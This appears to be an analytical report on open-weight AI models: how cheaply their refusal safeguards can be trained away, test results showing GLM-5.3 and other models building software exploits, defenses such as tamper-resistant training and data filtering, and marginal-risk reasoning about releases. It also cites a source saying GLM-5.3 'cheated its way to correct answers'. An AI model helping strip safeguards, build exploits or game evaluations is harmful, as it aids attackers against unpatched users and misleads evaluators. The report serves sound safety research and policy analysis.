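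Dombrowski and colleagues reviewed what other developers had disclosed by mid-2025 and found no sign that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their models after removing the safeguards. Governments have not done this testing either. The US government's AI testing center, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examined Z.ai's previous model in July 2026. In *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI notes that its misuse results are a lower bound because people can remove the refusals of open-weight models, but it tested only versions with the refusals intact.

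### Open-weight models since gpt-oss

OpenAI's reassuring result covered one model at one time. Open-weight models have improved a great deal since then, and in hacking they have moved closer to closed models. Britain's AI Security Institute found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that for most of 2025 the leading open-weight models matched closed models released six to ten months earlier. That lag has since shrunk to the four to seven months Hedlin cites.

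CAISI's scores on a test called ExploitBench show how fast open-weight models improved at hacking. An exploit is a program that uses a flaw in other software to make it do something its owner doesn't want. The test covers 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the official fix, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. The test counts up to 16 steps per flaw, from causing a crash to running any code the attacker likes. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June 2026, completed 21% of the possible steps. CAISI later measured 32% for Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 reached 38%, and Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld from general release because of its hacking ability, reached 57%.

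A year after OpenAI's study, nobody could assume that a new open-weight model would stay below a worrying level just because gpt-oss had. GLM-5.3 was a stronger reason not to assume this.

### Tests of GLM-5.3

In Anthropic's ExploitBench runs, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 of 410, as Vonk reports. Chance could easily explain a difference this small. If the attempts were independent, GLM-5.3's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from six percentage points lower than Mythos Preview's to three points higher. The real uncertainty is greater, because attempts on the same flaw tend to succeed or fail together.

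Anthropic also gave both models 100 tasks involving other open-source software. GLM-5.3 took full control of the program in 4% of them and Mythos Preview in 6%. GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 had scored zero, and Anthropic concluded that GLM-5.3 had crossed a threshold. In a less formal trial, GLM-5.3 worked on a popular browser for a day with less than an hour of a researcher's attention. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

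Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, benefits from a near tie because that result supports both its decision to restrict Mythos Preview and its argument that others should be more careful. GLM-5.3 can also look almost equal to Anthropic's restricted models or well behind them, depending on which model and which skill are compared. Baptista and Chen report Z.ai's own figures, which compare GLM-5.3 with the newer Mythos 5. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, against 78.0% for Mythos 5, but was slightly ahead on a test of finding and confirming flaws, with 84.5% to 83.8%.

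However, testers who don't sell a competing model confirm the main finding. Fasano and colleagues note that CAISI, in an assessment published on September 17, 2026, called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. GLM-5.3 scored about 9.8 out of 16 on ExploitBench in CAISI's assessment, according to *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), an article on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. The article is mainly about a test by Japan's AI Safety Institute, in which GLM-5.3 scored 8.34, compared with 3.37 for GLM-5.2 and 5.22 for Claude Opus 4.8.

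The security research firm Irregular tested something closer to a whole attack. It gave the model 13 scenarios drawn from real incidents, in which an attacker has to work through a simulated network in several dependent stages (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). GLM-5.3 completed three of them at least once, which required it to move between machines, write its own programs and repair them when they failed. Irregular had never recorded a stronger result for an open-weight model, though AsiaOne reports that GLM-5.3 still trails the leading models. Irregular had seen the beginnings of this ability in a closed model, GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, about eight months before GLM-5.3.

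### Why the numbers differ

The ExploitBench results for GLM-5.3 range from 4% to 61%, although every tester used the same 41 flaws.

| Tester | Result | Share | What the tester counted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 50 of 410 | 12% | Attempts that produced a complete exploit | Vonk |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute, first run | 0.61 of 16 | 4% | Average steps, one attempt per flaw | 日本時事新聞 |
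| Japan's AI Safety Institute, second run | 8.34 of 16 | 52% | Average steps, one attempt per flaw | 日本時事新聞 |
| Z.ai | 8.70 of 16 | 54% | Average steps | 日本時事新聞 |
| CAISI | About 9.8 of 16 | 61% | Average steps, best of three attempts | 日本時事新聞 |

Much of the spread in results comes from the scoring. Anthropic counted only complete exploits, whereas the other testers gave credit for each step towards one. In the Japanese institute's second run, GLM-5.3 gained the ability to run arbitrary code for 7 of the 41 flaws (17%). At Anthropic's 12% success rate, the total would have been about five. With so few flaws, a difference of two could be chance, so a score of 52% and a success rate of 12% may describe nearly the same performance.

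Whether it is more useful to count complete exploits or to give partial credit depends on the attacker. Someone who wants to take over a computer needs a complete exploit, and *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) says that Anthropic's researchers were most concerned by Mythos Preview's ability to assemble complete attack chains. But a skilled attacker could finish a partial exploit by hand. Partial credit also gives earlier warning. GLM-5.2 completed none of the exploits in the Japanese test, but its partial-credit score was well above zero, and its successor completed several.

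Scores also depend on the number of attempts. CAISI's is the highest partly because it counted the best of three attempts. If a model succeeds 12% of the time and each attempt is independent, it has a 32% chance of at least one success in three attempts and a 72% chance in ten. Real attempts are not independent, since a model that fails on a flaw once will often fail on it again. If Anthropic made ten attempts on each flaw, its 50 successes could have come from as few as five flaws. The best attempt is what matters to an attacker who can retry unnoticed, but the average matters more if a failure might raise an alarm.

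CAISI's best-of-three score for GLM-5.3 is higher than the 57% it reported for Mythos Preview in July, but the scores don't show which model is stronger unless CAISI also gave Mythos Preview three attempts.

The Japanese institute's two runs show how much the setup can affect a model's score. In the first, GLM-5.3 scored 0.61, far below its predecessor. The testers read the records and found that the model had submitted nothing for scoring in 32 of the 41 tasks. They changed three settings, mainly so that the model could see its own earlier reasoning, and the score rose to 8.34 with the same weights. They couldn't determine which of the changes raised the score.

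Safeguards make it harder to compare open models with closed ones. For its July report, CAISI switched off the filters around the American models to measure their full ability, but left their refusal training in place. Its scores for these models therefore show what they can do rather than what the public could get from them. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights, so for that model the two are the same.

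### How much the refusals held back

The published version of GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's tasks. CAISI had earlier found that GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 clearly malicious requests but never refused during ten exploit-building tasks of up to 300 rounds. Security researchers also build exploits, to show that a flaw is real, so such a task contains little to suggest that the user is an attacker.

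For this kind of work the safety gap is close to zero, and the stripped model is hardly more useful than the one Z.ai released. Paying to remove the safeguards makes a difference when the purpose is clear from the request, but an attacker can often leave the purpose out. The removal cost is therefore nearly irrelevant for GLM-5.3's most alarming skill. Even if Z.ai had found a way to make the refusals permanent, attackers could still get most of what they wanted.

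Biology is different because a question about making a pathogen more dangerous is suspicious however it is phrased. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions less often than other Chinese models, though much more often than American ones. Its refusals do withhold some answers here, but it is less clear how much those answers would help an attacker, because CAISI scored responses for compliance and detail, not for correctness.

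An attacker who gets a model to comply more often may not get more help from it. When CAISI used publicly known tricks to get around GLM-5.2's refusals, the answers often became less detailed, which a test that only counts refusals would not detect.

### What the tests leave out

All these results depend on how much the tester was willing to spend. The Japanese institute's run of 41 tasks took 74 hours and would have cost about $679 at Z.ai's prices, or less than $17 per flaw. A criminal group that expects a large ransom could spend far more on a single target. In another of Z.ai's tests, GLM-5.3 completed 105 attack-development tasks in two hours and 130 in six, while Mythos 5 went from 181 to 247. A test that stops while scores are still rising therefore misses the worst case, and a short test also understates the stronger model's lead.

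Tools also improve after the test ends. Changing three settings raised GLM-5.3's score more than thirteenfold, so better software for running agents may get more out of the same weights next year. OpenAI's result for gpt-oss has the same limit because it reflects the training methods and tools of August 2025.

Other features of the tests make a model look more dangerous than it is. ExploitBench runs V8 by itself, so an exploit that succeeds there would still have to get past a real browser's other defenses. The flaws are also already public, so the model's training data may have included descriptions of them. Irregular investigated the role of memory by planting flaws in open-source code and having GLM-5.3 look for them. In about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model had used its memory of the code. Remembering the original code makes a planted change easy to spot but helps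 less with a flaw that was there from the start. However, a memorized flaw works as well as a new one for an attacker who targets computers that nobody has updated.

Benchmarks also test hacking tasks separately, which may hide the largest gain to attackers. Saxe argues that no single task holds most cybercriminals back. A private model that helps with every task could change their business by letting one person supervise a team of agents as they break into networks, stay there and extend their access. A model might make this possible while scoring only moderately on each test. Irregular's scenarios come closest to measuring this gain, but 13 simulated networks can't show how many more victims a gang could handle in a month.

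Records of actual attacks would be better evidence, but so far they contain little. According to a summary of Nathan Lambert's analysis on the blog of the hosting company Donweb, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by October 6, more than a month after Z.ai published the weights. This is evidence against the most alarming predictions of immediate damage. It is weaker evidence about longer-term damage, because investigators can take months to trace a break-in, and a model that runs on the attacker's own machines leaves no record with any provider.

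## Whether developers can make removal expensive

Developers have some influence over how much removal costs. The $4,400 that Anthropic spent on GLM-5.3 partly reflects how Z.ai trained the model, and different training might have made the job longer or left the attacker with less to gain. Researchers have concentrated on two approaches. Tamper-resistant training aims to make refusals survive further changes to the weights. Data filtering keeps dangerous material out of the training data, so that a model without its refusals still lacks that knowledge. Filtering has held up better so far, but it suits only some subjects, and undoing it in today's research models takes less than $100 of computing.

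### Rehearsing the attack

Ordinary refusal training teaches a model to refuse as it stands and takes no account of what happens when someone changes the weights. In tamper-resistant training, the developer simulates an attack on the model during training and adjusts the weights until the model still refuses after the attack. The trouble is that every simulated attack is a small training run in itself, and running a new one before each adjustment soon becomes too expensive. Earlier methods therefore rehearsed only short attacks, some of them a single step long. (A step is one adjustment of the weights.)

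PATCHER, a method that researchers at Tsinghua University and other institutions described in June 2026 in *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), saves money by reusing each simulated attack. It alternates between two stages:

1. **Attack.** The program trains a copy of the model on harmful examples for 300 steps, then subtracts the original weights from the new ones. The difference, δ, records how far the attack moved each weight and in which direction.
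2. **Defense.** The program returns to the original weights, θ, and trains them on safe answers for 1,000 steps. At each step it measures the model's error twice, once with the weights as they are and once with δ added, and reduces a weighted average of the two:

loss = α × L(θ + δ) + (1 − α) × L(θ)

Here L is the error on safe answers. The researchers set α to 0.5, which gives both terms equal weight. The program then simulates a new attack on the improved model and repeats the cycle, for a total of 15 cycles.

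The model changes during the defense stage, so δ gradually goes out of date. The researchers showed mathematically that this matters less than simulating too short an attack. If η is the size of each training step, their bound on the error from a short simulation grows with η, while the part from reusing δ grows with η². With small steps, η² is far smaller than η, so it is better to simulate a long attack and use it many times.

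The PATCHER team attacked a defended model of 1.5 billion parameters by training it for 2,000 steps on data in which a fifth of the examples were harmful. The model then fully complied with 18.2%, 18.1% and 26.5% of the requests in three sets of harmful prompts. After the same attack, a model with ordinary refusal training complied with 56.0%, 38.8% and 58.6%, so PATCHER reduced compliance by 53.4% to 67.5%.

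Those reductions depend heavily on which AI model grades the answers. PATCHER cut average compliance by 59% according to the main judge's scores, but by only 22% to 27% when four other models graded the results. It still came out ahead with every judge, though by much less with those four.

The defense was also weaker against attacks that differed from the rehearsal. With harmful examples from two unfamiliar sources, the average reductions were 36.9% and 19.8%. A defended model of 8 billion parameters complied with more than half the requests in two of the three sets. Some changes to the attacker's training settings pushed compliance above 60%. However, PATCHER adds little to the cost of building a model. It took 2.25 times as long as ordinary safety training, or 1.55 times with the two stages running in parallel, but safety training is a small part of that cost.

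### Defenses under a longer attack

*A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, May 2026) tests what happens to other defenses when the attacker keeps training. It reviews fifteen methods and finds that all assume a limited attacker, for example one who makes only small changes to the weights or trains for a short time. Most are meant to stop the model from learning harmful behavior. The others are meant to make the model "self-destruct", so that an attacker who removes the refusals also ruins the model's general ability.

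The team applied six of these defenses to four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and attacked each combination at three training settings, for a total of 72 runs. It also attacked undefended copies the same way for comparison. At 21 points in each run, the team measured the model's general capability and scored its answers to harmful requests from 0 (no help) to 1 (very useful).

In all 72 defended runs, the attack left the model more harmful than it started, by an average of 0.372. For Llama 3.1 at the most aggressive setting, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527 and the undefended one at 0.528, so the defenses made almost no difference.

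However, the count of 72 includes increases as small as 0.022. A defense called VAA kept the harmfulness of the model Zephyr at or below 0.069 throughout, but it also lowered Zephyr's capability score before the attack from 0.664 to 0.425. On another model, Qwen3, VAA let harmfulness rise to 0.241, but capability fell from 0.455 to 0.255, roughly what random guessing would score, so an attacker would have little use for the model. A self-destruction method called CTRAP was less effective on Zephyr, where harmfulness reached 0.521 and capability fell only from 0.574 to 0.501.

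The study ran each attack only once and used a single collection of harmful examples, so it can't show how much the results vary by chance. PATCHER was not among the fifteen methods. Its developers tried longer attacks and found that it kept its advantage over ordinary refusal training, although the advantage shrank as the attacker used more examples.

### Why a fixed attack budget overstates durability

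A developer must choose a defense before release, but an attacker can decide afterwards how long to train. If one defense fails after 600 training steps and another never fails, both will pass a 500-step test, and the developer can truthfully report the same result for each. The testers chose the 500-step limit, and it may have little to do with how long an attacker would train.

Zloczower and colleagues adopt a check from older research on attacks against image classifiers, which is to double the length of the attack and see whether it succeeds more often. If it does, the original test was too short. Few realistic attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000. The team's own attack also had a limited number of steps, so VAA's result on Zephyr might not hold under a longer one.

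Besides length, a fixed test holds constant routine details such as the random seed. Zloczower and colleagues summarize earlier work in which changing such details overturned the published conclusions about two well-known defenses. Casper and colleagues see the same pattern across the field. The inventors of defenses often report resistance to thousands of harmful examples, but when other researchers test the same methods, the best last only several hundred steps.

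### Leaving the knowledge out

If developers filter a subject out of the training data, an attacker has to teach the model that subject. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how hard this is by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion word fragments. One model was trained on unfiltered data. For the others, the researchers removed documents about biology that could help someone make a weapon.

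The filter worked in two stages. A program searched every document for a list of technical terms and kept more than 90% of the documents without further checks. A small AI model then classified the rest as safe to keep or not. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training. A stricter version skipped the second stage and dropped every document the search flagged, which removed about 8% of the main training data, much of it harmless.

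The researchers measured what the models had learned with a published multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological weapons. A model can score 46% on this test by always choosing the longest answer, so they discarded questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a harder format that didn't show the model the options side by side, and in that format the filtered models did no better than chance. The filtered models' scores on unrelated subjects didn't fall.

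The filtered models then withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million word fragments of relevant scientific text, more than ten times as much as the best defenses added after training could withstand. In a test relevant to ordinary users, training on harmless encyclopedia text did not increase the models' knowledge of the dangerous topics, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a rival method that scrambles a model's processing of dangerous material. Teaching the models false biology as well added little protection and often raised their scores on the dangerous topics.

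### What followed in 2026

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) made the filter more precise by hiding individual word fragments instead of discarding whole documents. If an article about farming contains one sentence about a disease, a document-level filter has to keep or discard the entire article. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject because the models they could afford to train were too small to be dangerous.

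Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was no better at medicine than an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. When whole documents were filtered, the factor was about 30 instead of 7,000. These factors measure how little the model learned, but the attacker's extra work was much smaller. Undoing the finer filter took 13 times as much further training as undoing a standard "unlearning" method, which tries to erase knowledge after training. Undoing whole-document filtering took only 1.5 times as much, far below the tenfold advantage in *Deep Ignorance*.

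*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) describes models trained without viral proteins. Protein language models process the building blocks of proteins much as a chatbot processes text. Biologists use them to predict the effects of mutations, but someone could misuse them to help design a pathogen. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at tasks involving viruses, especially the larger models, and left them about as good at everything else. But further training on the missing proteins restored the lost ability, and for the largest model, with 3 billion parameters, the computing cost only $47 to $79.

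This study also compares removal costs across several sizes of one model family, which is missing for refusals. Full recovery took between 32 and 83 times as much computing for the 3-billion-parameter model as for one a twentieth of its size. In the formula cost = a × Nᵏ, that puts k between about 1.2 and 1.5, so the cost rises somewhat faster than model size. If the trend continued, recovery would cost roughly $10,000 to $70,000 for a model of 300 billion parameters. That is a long extrapolation from small protein models, and a chatbot might behave differently.

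*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, November 2026) combined filtering with active suppression. The method removed medical documents from the training data. After every 50 ordinary training steps, it then used some of those documents in one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. At 1 billion parameters, an attacker needed 2.09 million word fragments of medical text to bring the model up to the level of an unfiltered one, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. This advantage grew from threefold in the smallest model to twentyfold in the largest. The models lost little general ability, though they lost more in biology, the field closest to medicine.

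### How to state what a defense achieves

Twenty times the work still costs very little money. Training a 1-billion-parameter model on 2.09 million word fragments costs about four cents, assuming six operations per parameter for each fragment and Maiwald and colleagues' prices, compared with a fifth of a cent to undo filtering alone.

| Defense | Parameters | Result as reported | Computing cost of the attack | Source |
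|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering of biology text | 6.9 billion | Resisted up to 10,000 steps | About $50 | O'Brien and colleagues; cost from Maiwald and colleagues |
| Filtering of viral proteins | 3 billion | Full recovery after 12 to 20 GPU-hours | $47 to $79 | Maiwald and colleagues |
| Filtering of medical text | 1 billion | Recovery after 0.10 million word fragments | About $0.002 | Glarou and Jaggi; cost calculated |
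| Filtering plus suppression | 1 billion | Recovery after 2.09 million word fragments | About $0.04 | Glarou and Jaggi; cost calculated |

The models differ in size and training, and the teams defined recovery differently, so the rows aren't a ranking. They do show why the choice of unit matters, because the amount of work in a step can vary widely. Each step covered about 33,000 word fragments in *Deep Ignorance* but four short examples in the PATCHER tests. Casper and colleagues point out that researchers variously count steps, word fragments, computing and effort, and have not agreed on a standard.

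A useful evaluation would report the number of training steps and the amount of text in each, so that others can repeat the attack, and then convert the total into dollars. The dollar figure should include the cost of training data, labor, and failed attempts. The evaluation should also report how much general capability the model lost when the developer added the defense and when the attacker removed it, because a defense still has some value if the attacker can eliminate refusals only by making the model much weaker.

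Zloczower and colleagues plot harmfulness and capability throughout the attack, beside the same curves for an undefended model. Unlike a single number, these curves show whether the defense prevented the damage or only postponed it, and whether harmfulness was still rising when the test ended.

### What filtering cannot do

A model can use information it never learned if someone supplies that information at run time. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about dangerous biology and gave the models a scientific abstract containing each answer. The filtered models answered the questions well. Circuit breaking prevented models from using the supplied text, so it complements filtering. But no combination of the two methods held up when the researchers both supplied the text and trained the models further.

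This weakness matters more now that models routinely search the web. Filtering is still useful, because a person who can find the right paper could also read it without a model's help. Casper and colleagues add that human experts search their own field better than novices do, and the same may be true of models. A model without knowledge of virology might search for the wrong things or miss errors in its sources. They knew of no direct test of this in large models.

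Filtering training data also works better for removing knowledge than for changing behavior. Other researchers filtered out toxic text and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is because precise scientific knowledge comes from a small set of documents, while a model needs no special knowledge to be rude or willing to help a criminal. Developers who filter their data therefore still need to train the model to refuse harmful requests.

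Hacking is the most important case that filtering may not cover. Much dangerous biology is in a specialized literature that a developer can identify and remove with tolerable losses for other users. Breaking into a system takes the same skills as building and repairing one: reading unfamiliar code, working out why it fails and writing a program that triggers the failure. Removing all the material that teaches those skills would make a model a poor programming assistant, and programming is one of these models' main uses. Casper and colleagues list separating offensive hacking from defensive security as an open problem. GLM-5.3's published version refused none of Irregular's hacking tasks, so making refusals harder to remove wouldn't have helped there either.

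Even in science, whether filtering works depends on how it is done. Casper and colleagues report that filtering had no effect in one attempt by OpenAI's researchers on gpt-oss. It is hard for outsiders to determine why, since developers seldom disclose how much data they removed or how they chose it.

If a capability can be separated from the rest of a model, a developer can publish a version without it and keep a complete version for approved users. Doing this by filtering the training data requires training two models. Maiwald and colleagues describe an alternative, still at the research stage, in which training confines knowledge of a subject to a small part of the network, which the developer then deletes from the public version only. Some developers of biological models already withhold data. Evo 2's developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex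 organisms, and ESM3-open's developers excluded many viral proteins. Such omissions make a public model less useful to legitimate virologists, although the low cost of restoring the knowledge helps them as much as an attacker.

### How much resistance would be enough

One person can remove a model's safeguards and share the copy, so removal has to cost more than anyone willing to share the result will pay. A cost of $50 stops nobody who knows how to do it. A cost of $10,000 to $70,000 would put off most hobbyists, but a company, a criminal group or a few enthusiasts pooling their money could still afford it. At several million dollars, only governments and very rich organizations could pay. They would also have less reason to share the result, because a group that pays millions for a dangerous capability usually wants to keep it from its rivals. A high enough cost might limit copying as well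 as removal, though a single leak would undo this.

Current methods are far from that level. Casper and colleagues write that it isn't clear whether developers can build in enough resistance to create a meaningful barrier. O'Brien and colleagues also acknowledge the limits of their own result. Someone who can run 100 training steps almost certainly has the equipment and skill to run more, so a few thousand extra steps add very little to the cost.

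O'Brien and colleagues see more promise in the cost of data. The team that assembled the biology texts used in *Deep Ignorance*, along with the related tests, reported spending over $200,000. O'Brien and colleagues infer that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and find expert help to collect suitable material. Dangerous material should be harder to assemble than a harmless research substitute. But the barrier is lower when the missing knowledge is ordinary published science, and once one group has assembled a collection, it can be used on every later model. Nobody has measured how good the data must be for training on it to restore a dangerous capability.

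When critics say their defenses can be broken, the researchers reply that making removal burdensome was always the realistic goal. Maiwald and colleagues note that some people lack the data or the skill to restore what a filter removed. Delay can also help. If the first good copy of a future model with its safeguards removed took six months to appear instead of days, software companies could use the time to fix flaws the model can find, and health authorities could prepare for a specific threat.

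Hardened refusals deter less able attackers only until someone more able publishes a copy without them. Filtering the training data is a stronger deterrent because most people who make stripped models have no use for the missing knowledge. A hobbyist who removes refusals to write violent fiction, for example, has no reason to pay to teach the model virology. The copy they share will answer any question, but it will still contain little knowledge of pathogens. An attacker who wants that knowledge has to find the data and do the training, or find a copy from someone who already has.

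## Marginal risk: what a release adds to what already exists

If an attacker can get the same help from an older model, from a closed model whose filters miss the request, or from a textbook, withholding a new model's weights prevents very little. The decision should therefore depend on marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond that already posed by other models and tools. OpenAI argued partly in these terms when it published gpt-oss. Estimating marginal risk requires a baseline, meaning the existing models and tools to compare the release with, and two people with different baselines can reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

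### The six steps

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a procedure for estimating marginal risk, which they adapted from the way security specialists analyze threats to computer systems. An analyst takes one kind of misuse at a time and works through six steps:

1. Describe the threat: who would misuse the model, with what resources, and how.
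2. Estimate the existing risk, which is the risk of this harm without open-weight models.
3. List the existing defenses, both technical (such as spam filters) and legal.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. An open-weight model may only repeat what an encyclopedia already offers, or existing defenses may stop the attack whoever wrote it.
5. Judge how easily new or improved defenses could deal with any added risk.
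6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, such as how fast models will improve and how quickly attackers will adopt them.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They stress that an incomplete study may still be correct about what it covers. Researchers had shown, for example, that open-weight models could give accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics, but the same information was on the internet. Two studies from early 2024 found that language models gave people no significant advantage over the internet in finding what they would need for a biological attack. Those results apply to the models of that time, and researchers would have to repeat the comparison for today's models.

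### A worked case: attacking before the update arrives

In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues used the automated search for software flaws as one of their examples. They judged the marginal risk low because they knew of no evidence that malicious users had successfully automated the search with open-weight models. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) now provides stronger evidence about a closely related attack, which changes that assessment.

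The threat arises because Firefox, an open-source browser, has its security fixes published in the public code before users receive the update containing them. In the meantime, an attacker can use a fix to find the flaw and attack people who still have the old version. Suppose the attacker is a small criminal group with some programming skill and several thousand dollars to spend.

The existing risk is well above zero, because skilled attackers can do this work by hand and have long had automated tools to help. Kapoor and colleagues point out that attackers also have an advantage over defenders, because they need only one flaw that works, while the defender has to deal with all of them. But the work takes expertise, which our small group may not have.

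Existing defenses include automatic updates and rewards for people who report flaws instead of exploiting them. Defenders also build systems in layers, so that a flaw in one layer doesn't expose the rest.

For the fourth step, Lee tested whether GLM-5.3 could turn fixes that were public but not yet shipped into working attacks. It did so for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, and the attacks needed only one click from the victim. No earlier open-weight model seems to have offered anything similar. A joint assessment by UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that Kimi K3, released a few weeks before GLM-5.3, did not achieve full code execution on any of the 41 flaws in ExploitBench. The best closed models achieved it on about 20, but their providers can refuse such work and close accounts. So the release appears to have given our group an ability it could not easily have bought before. Lee's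 controlled test is evidence that the release added capability, but evidence of added harm would have to come from real victims, and by early October nobody had publicly traced a serious attack to GLM-5.3.

New defenses look feasible for Firefox itself. Its developers could shorten the time between publishing a fix and shipping it, which would also help against human attackers. Organizations that test every update for weeks before installing it are harder to protect.

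The main uncertainties are whether the test attacks would work on ordinary users' computers and whether a lack of technical skill was what held the group back. Criminals who can break in but cannot make money from it gain little from a cheaper exploit. The 2024 analysis also assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. GLM-5.3 makes both assumptions less likely to hold.

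On this evidence the marginal risk is real, and it falls mainly on people and organizations that are slow to update.

### Where removal cost enters

Removal cost played no part in the Firefox case. GLM-5.3 as published refused none of Irregular's hacking tasks, so an attacker may have nothing to remove. When refusals do get in the way, the removal cost belongs in the fourth step, as one of the attacker's expenses:

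gain from the release = (V_new − c) − V_old

An attacker's gain from a release is V_new − c − V_old, where V_new is what the attacker expects to make with the new model once its safeguards are removed, c is the cost of removing them, and V_old is what the attacker expects to make with the best alternative. If the result is negative, the attacker keeps the old tool and gains nothing.

A hypothetical fraud gang expects to make $50,000 using a model already in circulation whose safeguards have been removed. A new model would bring in $52,000, but removing its safeguards would cost $4,400, so the gang stays with the old one. If somebody else removes the safeguards and shares the result, the gang pays nothing for the removal and gains $2,000 by switching. If the new model would instead bring in $200,000, the gang gains $145,600 by switching if it pays for the removal and $150,000 if it doesn't,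 so the removal cost hardly matters.

The removal cost can therefore change the attacker's choice only when it is about as large as the new model's advantage over what already exists. If removal is free, the gain is V_new − V_old, which may still be zero. This is the gap in the argument from cheap removal: it establishes that attackers can have the stripped model and leaves open whether they would be any better off with it. (The attacker's profit is only a stand-in for risk, of course. A victim can lose far more than the attacker makes, and some attackers don't want money.)

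The formula also requires comparing the new model with older ones after safeguards have been removed from both. A developer who compares a new model that still refuses requests with an old one whose safeguards hobbyists have removed will underestimate what the release adds, because the new model's refusals hide part of its ability.

The ease of removing safeguards did matter in the other case that Kapoor and colleagues worked through, sexual images of real people made without their consent. People made such images with photo editors long before modern AI, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced more than 100,000 of them by 2020. But users could adapt open-weight image models to depict a particular person, and once someone shared an adapted model, others needed no skill to use it. Guardrails were easy to get around, and there were already victims. Kapoor and colleagues concluded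 that the marginal risk was considerable and that good defenses would be hard to find.

They add that even if future image models have robust safeguards, people will keep misusing the ones already released. This is awkward for the framework, because a new image model that is no better at producing these pictures than the old ones would add almost no marginal risk, however much harm the whole category does.

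### The choice of baseline

Kapoor and colleagues allow more than one baseline, including hypothetical ones such as releasing the same model only through a company's interface. The assessment of Kimi K3 shows how much the choice of baseline matters. UK AISI and CAISI had the model attack a simulated company network of about 20 computers, a 32-step task that they estimate would take a human expert 20 hours. On average, the model reached step 17.

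| Baseline | What it gives an attacker | What Kimi K3 adds |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | Information, but no steps carried out | 17 steps |
| Leading closed models, safeguards off | 28.5 steps on average | Nothing |
| Leading closed models, if their safeguards hold | No steps | 17 steps |
| GLM-5.2, already open-weight | 11 steps on average | 6 steps |
| GLM-5.3, open-weight about a month later | 54% on ExploitBench, against 32% for Kimi K3 | About a month's earlier access |

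Kimi K3 adds nothing to what closed models can do, but it may give a criminal far more help than those models will, because the public gets them with their safeguards on. Someone defending the release could accurately cite the 28.5 steps, and someone opposing it could accurately cite the closed models' safeguards.

The best baseline is whatever the attacker would use if the developer kept the weights private. If that is a closed model, the baseline depends on how well the model's safeguards work. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed release is safe, since a provider may struggle to tell a criminal from a security researcher. But the simple attacks that Fasano and colleagues tried on their own company's safeguarded models failed, which suggests that the gap between closed and open access is wide for an attacker of ordinary skill. A more persistent attacker needs only one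 session that works, so the baseline also depends on whether the provider notices failed attempts.

Web search is usually too low a baseline now. It made sense when the worry was that a chatbot would recite dangerous facts, but it makes almost any capable agent look like a large addition, even one that is worse than ten others already available for download. For an attacker who wants privacy from providers, the best open-weight model already released is a better comparison, though someone must still judge how much improvement is too much. Six more steps can matter, since Kimi K3 completed the entire attack in one of its ten attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, so this result shows an ability to break into small, poorly defended systems.

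The baseline should also include the price of using existing models, because models with similar test scores can differ widely in price. Britain's AISI found that DeepSeek's V4-Pro, an open-weight model, was about as good as the closed model Claude Opus 4.5 at short hacking tasks. On tasks that both solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task at list prices and V4-Pro cost 28 cents. With $1,000, an attacker could run 80 such tasks on Opus 4.5 and more than 3,500 on V4-Pro.

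### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

The capability lag is the number of months by which open-weight models trail the best closed ones. To measure it, testers find the most recent leading closed model that an open-weight model can match, then count the time between the two release dates.

AISI published its first estimate of the lag in hacking ability in July 2026. On 70 short tasks, from beginner to expert level, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. In the simulated company network, it got as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier. From these results, AISI estimated a lag of four to seven months, down from a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. CAISI (2026) separately matched GLM-5.2's hacking ability to that of a closed model from February 2026, a lag of four months,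 and its overall ability to that of one from December 2025, a lag of six months.

AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. It also cautions that the shorter lag doesn't show whether open-weight models will soon match the unusually large jump that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April.

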